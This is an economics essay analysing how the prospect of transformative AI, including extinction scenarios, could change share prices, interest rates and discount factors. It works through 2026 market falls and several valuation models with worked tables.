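The S&P 500 software and services index fell by more than 26 percent between late January and April 2026. Investors feared that customers would use AI to write their own programs, and that software companies charging per user would lose revenue if AI reduced the number of office workers. By 6 October the index was at its highest since November 2025 (Sunil, 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*).

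Near-term profits can't explain the fall, because at the end of March analysts still expected the sector's earnings to grow by 13.8 percent in 2026. If software companies had the same payout pattern as the baseline example and investors didn't change their forecasts for the first ten years, a 26 percent fall in price would require the value of payouts after year ten to fall by 33 percent. This was the same fear about incumbents as in the 1970s, but limited to one industry.

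The recovery doesn't settle whether the fear was justified. Expected earnings growth for 2026 had risen to 20.6 percent by October, and some of the sector's largest gains were in cybersecurity, where AI has increased demand. In August, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) called the fall a misguided panic. *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong* (Selland, 2026) replies that the fear was early, and that AI companies will take over personal software first and large companies' systems later, one task at a time. Good profits in 2026 fit either view, because the original fear was about later years. A strategist quoted by Sunil expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when more data centers will be running.

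### The falls of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq 5.5 percent. Stanciuc links the fall to the midterm elections two days earlier, in which voters backed limits on data centers. Damodaran sees the elections as a catalyst, and thinks investors are starting to distinguish between groups of AI companies they used to treat alike. Suppliers sell chips, electrical equipment and power. Builders own the data centers and lease them. Product firms rent that capacity to sell AI services, and customers pay for the services.

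Suppliers' shares fell the most that day. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD lost 9.3 and 17.3 percent, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, lost 7.5 percent. The four largest builders, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, lost between 2 and 4 percent, less than the overall market. Few product firms had listed by then, and Anthropic listed two weeks later.

This pattern fits the data center explanation. A limit on construction immediately reduces suppliers' orders, while builders that spend less keep more cash. If investors had mainly lowered their estimates of what customers will pay for AI, the builders would probably have had larger losses, because they need that revenue to recover their spending. But the four large builders also earn money from advertising, shopping and ordinary software. CoreWeave, a builder that depends almost entirely on AI, lost 9.8 percent, so investors may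 have become less confident about AI revenue too.

Current profits are also weak evidence about later ones, partly because Damodaran's groups record the same spending at different times. If a builder buys $100 of chips that cost the supplier $40 to make, the supplier reports a profit of $60 this year. The builder spreads the cost over, say, five years and reports an expense of $20 this year. Their combined profit rises by $40 before any customer has paid for AI. Damodaran puts all revenue from AI products and services at about $250 billion a year. Nvidia alone reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, a rate of more than $460 billion a year. Chip sales can't indefinitely exceed what customers pay for AI, so either AI revenue will grow several times over or the suppliers' profits will shrink.

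A larger fall followed in the week to 20 November, when the Nasdaq lost 10 percent and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Croucher attributes this mainly to the cost of financing AI, at a time when government bond yields were near 5 percent and Anthropic's record listing was testing how much investors would pay. Nvidia's shares fell by 23 percent, partly because of the scandal over its chief executive's resignation. Large investors interviewed for Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* saw no single cause, and one firm said that expectations had simply been too high. None of these explanations requires investors to have changed their minds about what AI will be able to do.

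Hardware, data center and energy shares fell the most in the five weeks to 28 July, while shares in companies that sell AI applications rose, according to MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026). A fall in "AI shares" can therefore reflect a change in investors' opinion about which companies will profit, with little change in the total profit they expect.

### The factor k

Let k be the payouts that today's shareholders receive from listed companies after transformative AI arrives, divided by what they would have received in the same years on the baseline path. Payouts are net of any new money the shareholders put in. If k is 1, AI makes no difference to them, and if k is 0, they lose everything from that point on. The four premises become four factors, each relative to the baseline:

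k = output × capital's share of income × part earned by companies listed today × part their present shareholders keep

Because payouts may move away from the baseline gradually, k is an average over all the years after arrival, weighted by the present value of the baseline payouts. If payouts grow by 10.8 percent a year instead of 5.5 percent for twenty years, and by 5.5 percent after that, they end up 2.65 times as high as in the baseline. The average is lower, at 2.3, because the gap is smaller in the early years. The table uses 2.3 as the output factor, except in the row for Caballero's model, which uses the example above.

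| What happens | Output | Capital's share | Companies listed today | Present shareholders | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share rises, and today's companies own what is scarce | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Everyone keeps their present share | 2.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Today's companies lose ground as old ones did after 1974 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 1.8 |
| New money pays for the new capital (Caballero) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
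| New companies take most of the profits, and the tax on profits rises to 50 percent | 2.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Extinction, or seizure without compensation | any | any | any | 0 | 0 |

If people survive and shareholders keep their property, a reasonable range for k is roughly 0.5 to 3. This range is a judgment, since nobody has measured these factors for a technology like this. Values near 1 deserve as much weight as values of 2 or 3, because competition, new companies and the cost of new capital all push k towards 1 or below, even when output grows quickly.

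The upper end is less certain because output has no obvious ceiling. An economy that outgrew the baseline by 25 percent a year for a decade would end up 9.3 times as large as the baseline. Even if today's shareholders got only a third of their proportional share, their payouts would be about three times the baseline.

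## What transformative AI would do to discount rates

If transformative AI doubled payouts to today's shareholders (k = 2), share prices could still fall, because investors who expect to be much richer value each later dollar less. The standard theory expresses this as a higher discount rate. But the economy could also grow quickly while the people who set asset prices become poorer. If they expect that, they value each later dollar more, and the discount rate is lower.

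### Growth and the interest rate

The number γ, which measures how strongly expected growth raises the interest rate, also measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If someone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services in a year) grows by a factor of C, an extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) times as much to them as before. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if γ is 1 and three quarters if γ is 2.

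Now consider an investor who lends $1 for a year. The investor is content with this amount of lending if the repayment is worth exactly as much to them as the dollar they gave up:

1 = (1 + real rate) × (1 + consumption growth)^(−γ) / (1 + impatience)

Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. For small percentages the equation becomes

real rate ≈ impatience + γ × consumption growth

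If everyone expects faster growth, they all want to spend some of their future income now. They can't all borrow at once, because every borrower needs a lender, so the interest rate rises until people are willing to wait. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) illustrates the effect with impatience of 1 percent and a γ of 1. Growth of 1 percent a year then implies a real interest rate of 2 percent, while growth of 30 percent, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, implies 31 percent.

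Uncertainty works in the other direction. Suppose AI is equally likely to double an investor's consumption or halve it. Average consumption rises by 25 percent, but with γ equal to 2 an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much in the good case and four times as much in the bad one. On average a safe dollar becomes 2.1 times as valuable, so the investor will lend at a lower rate. If growth follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for its logarithm), the full relation is

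real rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected consumption growth − ½ × γ² × variance of growth

When consumption growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a year, the last term is less than a tenth of a point at γ = 2. If AI raised the standard deviation to 10 points, the term would be 2 points, enough to cancel the effect of one extra point of growth.

Estimates of γ vary widely. Gormsen and Lazarus's split of interest rates gave a value of about 2. Chow and colleagues compared changes in real interest rates with changes in ten-year growth forecasts for up to 89 countries, and their estimates averaged 0.53. Errors in measuring expected growth would push such estimates towards zero, so the true value may be higher. Chow and colleagues also cite a study of British mortgage borrowers that implies a γ of 10.

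The relation also holds only if extra money becomes less valuable as people consume more. If people care only about how much they consume relative to others, an AI boom that enriches everyone equally leaves the value of an extra dollar unchanged. New products could have a similar effect, since a rich person has more use for money if it can buy, say, an extra decade of healthy life. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts that this weakens the argument from interest rates, but still expects an AI boom to reduce the value of extra consumption. That seems the better guess, because new products would have to keep pace with very fast growth to prevent the reduction.

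Federal Reserve policymakers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) describes Fed governor Michael Barr's argument that AI will raise them because companies will want more money to invest and households that expect higher wages will save less. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran argue that AI lowers production costs and inflation, which lets the Fed keep rates lower. Their argument explains why a central bank could hold short-term rates down for a while, but not why savers would accept a lower return for decades.

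Barr's point about investment has an exception too. Andrews and Farboodi note that companies may postpone an investment they can't reverse until they know more about its profits, which reduces demand for funds even when the news about productivity is good.

### Extinction as extra impatience

A dollar due next year is worth nothing to an investor if humanity dies out first. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction therefore reduces the value of the repayment by 1 percent, just as an extra percentage point of impatience would:

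real rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected consumption growth − ½ × γ² × variance of growth

A 10 percent chance spread evenly over ten years adds about one percentage point to the real rate during those years. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the opposite extreme has a similar effect, because money would also be worth nothing if AI gave everyone everything they wanted.

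Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues review studies that found that a new AIDS treatment in Malawi increased saving, and that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people could still leave money to their children, which extinction would rule out, and there were too few of them to move an economy's interest rate.

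Extinction raises the safe interest rate without raising the equity risk premium, because it wipes out bonds and shares alike. A depression or an ordinary war can raise the premium, because government bonds may keep paying while companies cut their dividends. A share valuation should count extinction only once, so if k is already set to zero in the futures where humanity dies out, the discount rate for the remaining futures should not include the chance of extinction.

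### When faster growth lowers share prices

If growth in consumption and company payouts rises permanently by 1.5 percentage points and the equity risk premium stays the same, payout growth in the baseline example goes from 5.5 to 7 percent and the discount rate rises by γ × 1.5 points. The price is next year's payout of $2.50 divided by the gap between the discount rate and payout growth, r − g.

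| γ | Discount rate | r − g | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.75 percent | 1.75 percent | $143 |
| 1 | 9.5 percent | 2.5 percent | $100 |
| 2 | 11 percent | 4 percent | $63 |
| 10 | 23 percent | 16 percent | $16 |

At γ = 1 the two effects cancel exactly. At γ = 2, faster growth cuts shareholders' wealth by more than a third on the day they learn of it, even though every payout after the first is larger than they had expected. That loss would disappear if payout growth rose by twice as much as consumption growth, which is close to the ratio in Gormsen and Lazarus's forecasts.

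So far γ has described both reluctance to consume much less now than later and risk aversion, which is reluctance to consume much less in an unlucky future than in a lucky one. Someone could strongly dislike gambles and still be willing to postpone a holiday. Economists can separate the two attitudes by using recursive preferences. Chow and colleagues explain that expected growth then affects the real interest rate only through the reluctance to shift spending over time.

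Many papers on asset prices set this reluctance below 1. With a value of two thirds, the extra 1.5 points of growth raise the discount rate by only one point, and the baseline price climbs to $125 however much investors dislike risk. (Macroeconomists more often choose values above 1, which would lower the price.)

Risk aversion matters again when nobody knows whether AI will arrive. Suppose AI would permanently double the consumption of an investor whose risk aversion is 3 and whose reluctance to shift spending over time is 1. If the doubling is certain, a dollar received afterwards has half its usual value. If it is only possible, a dollar in a future with AI is worth an eighth as much as a dollar at the same date in a future without it, because comparisons between possible futures depend on risk aversion. Investors can therefore place little value on payouts in a possible AI boom and still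 pay high prices once they are sure it is coming.

### When the gains go to other people

The theory so far predicts that good news about AI will raise interest rates, but this has not happened. Christensen and Rudebusch measured how four estimates of the long-run real interest rate changed in the three days around each major AI release in the first half of the 2020s. The estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in total across the releases.

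One response is to drop the assumption that a single average investor sets all prices. But differences between people don't by themselves break the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues describe a benchmark model in which each household's income is risky, but the risk is unrelated to how the whole economy performs. People save more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate at every growth rate, but an extra percentage point of growth still raises the interest rate by as much as it would without that risk. For faster growth to lower interest rates instead, AI has to change who gets the income.

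In a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity risk premium widens from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. The paper's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*.

Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. If the people who set the price of safe bonds don't share in those gains, or lose their wages, their consumption can fall while the economy grows. Suppose workers consume $60 of every $100 and owners consume $40. AI then doubles the total to $200, of which workers get $45 and owners $155. With γ equal to 2, an extra dollar is now worth 1.8 times as much to workers as before, and 93 percent less to owners. Workers who see this coming will pay more for a safe bond, which lowers its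 yield.

The owners in this example would like to borrow against their future wealth, and that borrowing would push the yield back up. The yield can fall only if something limits their borrowing. Lenders might refuse to accept the risk, or the owners might fear having to repay the debt if AI never produces the wealth they expect.

In this model, shares can lose value even when the interest rate falls. The premium is so large that the discount rate on shares ends up above 20 percent. Unless the safe rate started above 5 percent, the discount rate rises by more than the nine points that AI adds to growth. If payouts only keep pace with the economy, r − g then widens and shares lose value relative to current payouts. A fall in bond yields therefore would not show that distant profits had become more valuable.

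Interest rates can also fall without anyone becoming poorer. In Caballero's model of an AI boom, as Andrews and Farboodi summarize it, the gains go mainly to wealthy households, which save a larger part of their income the richer they get. Their extra savings push rates down and help to support high share valuations. Maresca's and Caballero's explanations could both account for lower yields around AI news, but they have very different implications for shares.

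### A race to own capital

A year earlier, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, had reached the opposite conclusion about interest rates. In this model AI replaces all human workers on the day it arrives, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI workers, and each household's share of them depends on how much capital it owns at that moment:

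household's share of AI labor ∝ (its capital / average capital)^m

The exponent m determines how much a household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth. If m is 0, every household receives the same share and loses nothing. If m is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labor, and if m is 2 it gets 21 percent more.

Maresca used forecasts from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting website Metaculus for the chance of transformative AI arriving in each year, then calculated interest rates for the first year in which households hold these beliefs.

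| Source of the forecast | m | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.1 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.9 percent | 12.2 percent |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.9 percent | 13.3 percent |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.1 percent | 5.7 percent |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.3 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.5 percent | 15.4 percent |

When m is 0, only expected growth affects interest rates. Expected growth raises the thirty-year rate by several points but hardly changes the one-year rate, because AI is unlikely to arrive within a year. The race to own capital adds much more to rates. Capital earns its ordinary return and also improves the household's position when AI arrives, while a bond pays only interest. Households will therefore hold bonds only if the interest compensates them for giving up that better position.

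Households in the model save about 80 percent of the economy's output in the first year of the race. So much new capital drives down the ordinary return on capital, yet the interest rate stays high. Because the households are identical and save equally, none ends up wealthier than the others, and all would be better off if they could agree to save less. Maresca calls the savings rate extreme and expects real households to react less strongly.

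The high interest rate depends on the assumption that bonds don't count towards a household's share of AI labor. If all wealth counted, bonds would offer the same advantage as capital and would not need to pay more. Households would still save heavily, capital's return would still fall, and the interest rate would fall with it. It is hard to see why a billionaire with government bonds would have much less influence over AI than one with factories, unless AI arrived too suddenly to exchange the bonds for factories.

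AI moves income from workers to owners of capital in both of Maresca's models. In the 2025 model, everyone can still become an owner by saving, so people want capital and will hold bonds only if they offer a high return. In the 2026 model, the people who price bonds can't share in the gains, so they want safety, and shares have to offer a high return instead. The 2025 model doesn't predict a share boom either, despite the strong demand for capital. Households can always turn a dollar of output into a dollar of new capital, so the price of existing capital never rises.

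### AI shares as insurance

People who expect to lose from AI can also protect themselves by buying shares in AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how this affects share prices. In the model, there is a small chance each year that AI productivity jumps and raises the whole economy's consumption by 50 percent. The jump also halves a typical household's share of the total, so the household's consumption falls by 25 percent. The rest goes to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares the household can't buy.

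The household can buy listed AI shares, which initially pay 15 percent of all dividends. After the jump they pay 32 percent of a total that is 50 percent larger, so their dividends are 3.2 times as high as before. Dividends from other companies rise by 20 percent. Chen sets γ at 4, so an extra dollar is worth 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2, times as much to the household after the jump as before it. Like fire insurance, AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs money.

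If the chance of a jump is 1 percent a year and there is no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. One can find out how much of this is insurance by changing the household's outcome in the same equations.

| What happens to the household's consumption | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares, in years of dividends |
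|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25 percent (Chen's case) | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| Stays the same | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Rises by 50 percent, like the whole economy's | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| No jump is possible | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The dividends are the same in the first three rows. Most of the high price of AI shares comes from the household's fear of becoming poorer, and this fear raises the price of other shares too. If the household shared fully in the boom, even AI shares would be slightly cheaper than in a world with no prospect of AI, although the boom would more than triple their dividends.

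Extinction risk weakens the effect, because shares can't insure anyone against extinction. If a fifth of the jumps ended in extinction, AI shares would cost 20.5 times their dividends and other shares 12.0 times. Chen also considers a jump that makes the economy ten times as large but halves the household's consumption. The household would then value AI shares so highly that the model gives no finite price for them, which is a reason not to take its exact numbers too seriously.

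AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote almost all of this paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave them a page-and-a-half outline and 25 tests, and they revised the text until he was satisfied, although it never passed every test. He then corrected a few errors by hand. His preface lists remaining mistakes, including a flawed proposition about when households would try to block AI development, but the share prices quoted above follow from the model's equations.

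It is less clear whether the insurance motive is important in real markets. Chen observes that the Nasdaq index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster growth in technology companies' earnings could also explain that. The motive depends on ordinary investors being unable to buy into large AI fortunes, and the 2026 listings of SpaceX and Anthropic have opened up some of them. It also depends on whether the people who buy AI shares would lose from AI, since someone who already owns many shares and earns little from work has less to insure.

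### The factor c

All these models depend on the prospects of the marginal investor, the person whose decision to buy or sell sets the price. Let c be that investor's consumption after transformative AI arrives, divided by their consumption in the same years on the baseline path. A dollar paid after arrival is worth c^(−γ) times as much to them as a dollar paid at the same date without AI. If risk aversion differs from the reluctance to shift spending over time, γ is risk aversion when the change in consumption is uncertain and one-off.

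Suppose AI raises shareholders' payouts to 2.3 times the baseline. An investor who lives entirely on those payouts has a c of 2.3. If another investor would have funded half of their spending from wages, and AI eliminates those wages, their c is only 1.15.

| Marginal investor | c | Value of a dollar at γ = 1 | Value of a dollar at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives on share payouts | 2.3 | $0.43 | $0.19 |
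| Half from payouts, half from wages that disappear | 1.15 | $0.87 | $0.76 |
| Consumption unchanged | 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Household in Chen's model | 0.75 | $1.33 | $1.78 |

Nobody can observe c directly, and it may differ between markets, since different investors may set the prices of government bonds and Nvidia shares. c is also linked to k. The more of their income investors draw from shares, the more a rise in payouts makes them richer, and the less each extra dollar of payouts is worth to them.

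## How much a 10 percent chance within ten years should move prices

*What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* argues that even a 10 percent chance of superintelligent AI within ten years should multiply the value of leading AI companies, because the company that built it would take in about $3.9 trillion a year if it captured 5 percent of world output. The essay finds no such rise in the shares of Alphabet, which owns the AI laboratory DeepMind, and concludes that investors don't expect superintelligence soon.

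That argument uses only k, the change in what shareholders receive. It leaves out c, the change in what investors consume, which determines how much they value each dollar they receive later. With both included, the same 10 percent chance could raise share prices a lot, hardly move them, or lower them by up to 9 percent.

### A market with two possible futures

Suppose the baseline market is worth $100 when nobody expects transformative AI. Payouts in the first ten years account for $20.90 of that and later payouts for $79.10. Investors then learn that AI will arrive at the end of year T with probability p, and otherwise will never arrive.

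An asset's price is the sum of its payments in every possible future, each multiplied by the probability of that future and by the value investors place on a dollar in it. Economists call that value the stochastic discount factor. It is lower for later dates and for futures in which investors are rich. Andrews and Farboodi start from the same equation.

If AI arrives, each later payout is k times what it would have been, and each dollar of it is worth c^(−γ) times as much to investors. Payouts after arrival are therefore worth R times their baseline value, where

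R = k × c^(−γ)

R is the revaluation factor. If s is the share of value beyond year T and P0 is the price without AI, the new price is

price = (1 − p) × P0 + p × [(1 − s) × P0 + s × R × P0]

Subtracting P0 and dividing by it leaves

price change = p × s × (R − 1)

If R is 2 and AI arrives in year 10, the future with AI is worth $20.90 plus twice $79.10, or $179.10. The future without AI is worth $100. Weighting these values at 10 percent and 90 percent gives $107.91, a rise of about 8 percent.

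The formula assumes that neither payouts nor investors' consumption changes before AI arrives. But companies may cut payouts to build data centers. If they cut payouts by 38 percent for ten years, whether or not AI arrived, the loss would cancel the 8 percent gain.

It also assumes that k and c stay constant after arrival and don't depend on other events, such as recessions. If they vary over time, R is the average of k × c^(−γ) over the later years, weighted by the baseline value of each year's payouts. Investors are assumed to agree on p and all respond at once, and the starting price is assumed to contain no allowance for AI. The probability p is the true one, unadjusted for risk, because c^(−γ) already accounts for investors' dislike of risk. A single γ is assumed to describe both their risk aversion and their reluctance to shift spending over time.

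### The price change for each value of R

The table uses a p of 10 percent. In the last column, arrival is equally likely at the end of each of the ten years, so more payouts come after arrival on average. This raises s from 0.79 to 0.88.

| R | Price change, arrival in year 10 | Price change, arrival spread over years 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 percent | −9 percent |
| 0.5 | −4 percent | −4 percent |
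| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +8 percent | +9 percent |
| 5 | +32 percent | +35 percent |
| 10 | +71 percent | +79 percent |

Shareholders face a limited possible loss and an unlimited possible gain. Even if AI's arrival were certain to end all payouts, there would still be a 90 percent chance that payouts were unaffected, and shareholders would collect any due before it arrived. A 10 percent chance of losing all payouts after year 10 should therefore lower share prices by less than twice the market's one-day fall on 5 November 2026.

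Siddarth S reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Goldman Sachs attributed about 75 percent of the S&P 500's equity value to the period beyond ten years, close to a 25-year high. Using 0.75 for s instead of 0.79 would matter far less than the uncertainty about R. It would make every price change in the middle column about 5 percent smaller, so +71 would become +68.

### What lies behind R

Very different changes in payouts and consumption can produce the same R, and R can vary widely for the same change in payouts. The table again assumes a 10 percent chance of arrival in year 10.

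| What happens after arrival | k | c | γ | R | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payouts and consumption both rise tenfold | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with a higher γ | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | −7 percent |
| Payouts rise tenfold, consumption is unchanged | 10 | 1 | any | 10 | +71 percent |
| Payouts triple, consumption falls by a fifth | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 4.7 | +29 percent |
| Payouts rise 2.3-fold, investors live on them | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2 | 0.43 | −4 percent |
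| Payouts rise 2.3-fold, wages that paid for half of consumption disappear | 2.3 | 1.15 | 2 | 1.7 | +6 percent |
| New companies and higher taxes take most of the profits | 0.6 | 1 | any | 0.6 | −3 percent |

Payouts rise tenfold in each of the first three rows. At γ = 2, a dollar is worth a hundredth as much to someone who consumes ten times as much, so a payout ten times as large is worth a tenth as much to them. The price rises by 71 percent only if the investors who set it gain nothing from AI except through the small additional holdings they might buy.

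The same arithmetic applies if the payouts of the essay's superintelligence company could rise a hundredfold. If investors' consumption stays the same, a 10 percent chance of that rise makes the company almost nine times as valuable today. If their consumption also rises tenfold and γ is 2, R is 1 and the price doesn't move.

One of the essay's readers suggested that after a very rapid transition, everyone might be about equally well off whether or not they owned Alphabet shares. The essay's writer replied that investors who believed this would still react strongly. But if the shares became worthless to their owners, R would be 0, and a 10 percent chance of this would lower the price by only 8 percent.

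A commenter on an essay by Chow and colleagues argues that donors who want to influence how AI develops should value a dollar more if AI turns out to be important, and should therefore buy more AI shares than other investors do. Such donors would use a higher R than the table's, but they could raise market prices only if they had enough money to invest.

Chen's model provides published prices to compare with the formula. In that model, the jump makes the household poorer and AI dividends larger, which gives AI shares an R of about 10 and other shares an R of 3.8. In the baseline market, a 10 percent chance of this jump in year 10 would raise the price of AI shares by 72 percent and of other shares by 22 percent.

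Chen's own figure is higher: a 1 percent yearly chance of a jump, which is close to 10 percent over ten years, raises the price of AI shares by 179 percent. But that chance never expires, and the economy can jump more than once. For Chen's market, the formula gives a rise of 58 percent for a single jump within ten years and 87 percent for a single jump at any date. The possibility of further jumps accounts for the rest of the 179 percent. Repeats hardly matter when jumps are rare. With a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, Chen's AI shares cost 10.4 times their dividends, about 10 percent more than without AI, and the single-jump formula gives almost the same price.

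### A mixed case that includes extinction

Nobody knows which of these outcomes AI would bring, so investors have to average over them. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. The example below counts the full 10 percent as extinction. The other probabilities are illustrative, and γ is 2.

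| If AI arrives | Chance | k | c | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10 percent | 0 | – | 0 |
| Payouts rise, half of investors' income disappears | 40 percent | 2.3 | 1.15 | 1.74 |
| Payouts rise, investors share fully in the boom | 30 percent | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| New companies take most of the profits | 20 percent | 0.6 | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| Average | | 1.73 | | 0.92 |

With an average R of 0.92, a 10 percent chance that AI arrives within ten years lowers the price by 0.7 percent. Payouts after arrival are 73 percent higher on average, even when payouts are counted as zero in cases of extinction, but most of the gain comes when investors are richer and need the money less.

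Removing extinction and scaling up the other chances changes the result only from −0.7 to +0.1 percent. The result depends more on who the investors are. If those in the second row consumed 25 percent less than on the baseline path, instead of 15 percent more, the average R would be 1.86 and the price would rise by 7 percent.

A higher chance of extinction would require larger gains in the other futures to offset it. If half of AI futures ended in extinction, R would have to average 2 in the rest to keep the price unchanged.

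### A lasting rise in growth

So far AI has raised payouts and consumption once, to a new level. If it raises their growth rate instead, k and c start at 1 and keep rising. Suppose both grow by an additional Δ percentage points a year for ever. As before, payout growth then rises by Δ and the discount rate by γ × Δ. The gap between the two is 2.5 points in the baseline, so

R = 2.5 / (2.5 + (γ − 1) × Δ)

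Judging by survey forecasts, Δ might be between about 0.5 and 3.3 percentage points. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports a survey in which the median economist expected yearly growth in 2050 of 2 percent if AI progressed slowly and 3.5 percent if it progressed rapidly, a difference of 1.5 points. AI experts expected 5.3 percent with rapid progress, 3.3 points above the economists' slow case. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports a survey in which most groups expected AI to add about half a point.

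The table shows how a 10 percent chance of each increase, starting after year 10, would change the price. The last column is for investors whose own consumption doesn't grow any faster, so the discount rate stays at 8 percent.

| Additional growth | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | Discount rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | +1 percent | 0 | −1 percent | +2 percent |
| 1.5 points | +3 percent | 0 | −3 percent | +12 percent |
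| 3.3 points | +15 percent | 0 | −5 percent | no finite price |

In the last entry, payout growth of 8.8 percent would exceed the discount rate.

Economists disagree about which column is right. Chow and colleagues' estimates of γ range from 0.2 to 1, which implies that 1.5 additional points of growth would raise share prices by between 7 percent and zero. Their co-author Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each additional point of growth should add roughly one point to real interest rates, which corresponds to a γ of 1 and no effect on share prices. The economist John Cochrane, whom Chow and colleagues cite, argues that in practice higher growth lowers share prices.

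AI could also make growth less predictable, which would raise the return investors require. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the possibility of repeated AI booms raises the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point and the equity risk premium by about three points. With a discount rate 3.5 points higher, payouts would have to grow 3.5 points faster to keep R at 1. If they grew only 1.5 points faster, R would be 0.56, and a 10 percent chance would lower the price by 3.5 percent.

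Banks have published estimates for smaller changes in growth. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 points a year for ten years. In its valuation model, earnings then grow by 5.4 percent a year over twenty years instead of 4.9 percent, which raises the fair value of the S&P 500 by 9 percent. Its other productivity scenarios give gains of 5 to 14 percent. Half a point of extra growth for twenty years would raise the baseline price by about 8 percent, which is close to Goldman's 9 percent.

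But the 9 percent gain assumes that AI certainly delivers this growth and that interest rates stay the same. A 10 percent chance of that growth would raise share prices by only 0.9 percent. Goldman calculates that a rise in interest rates of 0.3 percentage points would cancel the entire 9 percent gain. It also finds that productivity growth over five-year periods explains only 1 percent of the variation in S&P 500 returns over the same periods. This would fit with higher payouts and higher discount rates often offsetting each other, though many other things move share prices too.

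AI could also reduce growth for existing companies. GMT Eight's *AI Disruption Reshapes US Equity Valuations* (2026) reports Goldman's estimate that a one-percentage-point drop in long-term growth would lower the combined value of a company's shares and debt by about 15 percent on average, and by 29 percent for fast-growing companies. A 10 percent chance of that drop would lower that value by about 1.5 percent on average, and by 2.9 percent for fast-growing companies.

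### News and what is already in the price

The calculations so far start from a market that gives AI no chance at all. If investors already believe in a probability p0 and raise it to p1, the price changes by

(p1 − p0) × s × (R − 1) / [1 + p0 × s × (R − 1)]

With an R of 5 and arrival in year 10, the price rises by 32 percent if investors raise their estimate of the chance from 0 to 10 percent, but by only 14 percent if they start at 5 percent. If they already believed the chance was 10 percent, hearing that figure would not change the price, while learning that AI would never arrive would lower it by 24 percent.

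Share prices may already reflect much of this effect. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*, reports that the value of AI-related companies had risen by more than $19 trillion since November 2022. Goldman's central estimate of the present value of the income AI would add for capital owners was $8 trillion, with a range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. Some of the rise in company value reflects profits unrelated to AI. The bank also warns that investors may be valuing chip designers, model developers and data center owners as if each could win profits that they will have to share. The values of k that investors expect for each company would then add up to more than the whole market can have.

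Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets can Save Event Studies*, show that the same problem affects event studies, which measure how prices change around a piece of news. The result depends on how likely investors thought the event was beforehand. They propose using prediction markets, where people bet on events, to measure that probability. If the chance of transformative AI in such a market rose from 10 to 12 percent on a day when AI news lifted share prices by 0.8 percent, R would be about 1.5, assuming arrival in year 10.

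A price change is little help in estimating R unless we also know how much the probability changed. Alphabet's shares rose by roughly 4 percent and the Nasdaq by 2 percent during the match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The superintelligence essay cites this small difference as evidence against short timelines. If R for Alphabet were 100, a lead of 2 points would mean that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of AI in year 10 by only 0.03 percentage points, compared with 5 points, a large revision, if R were 1.5.

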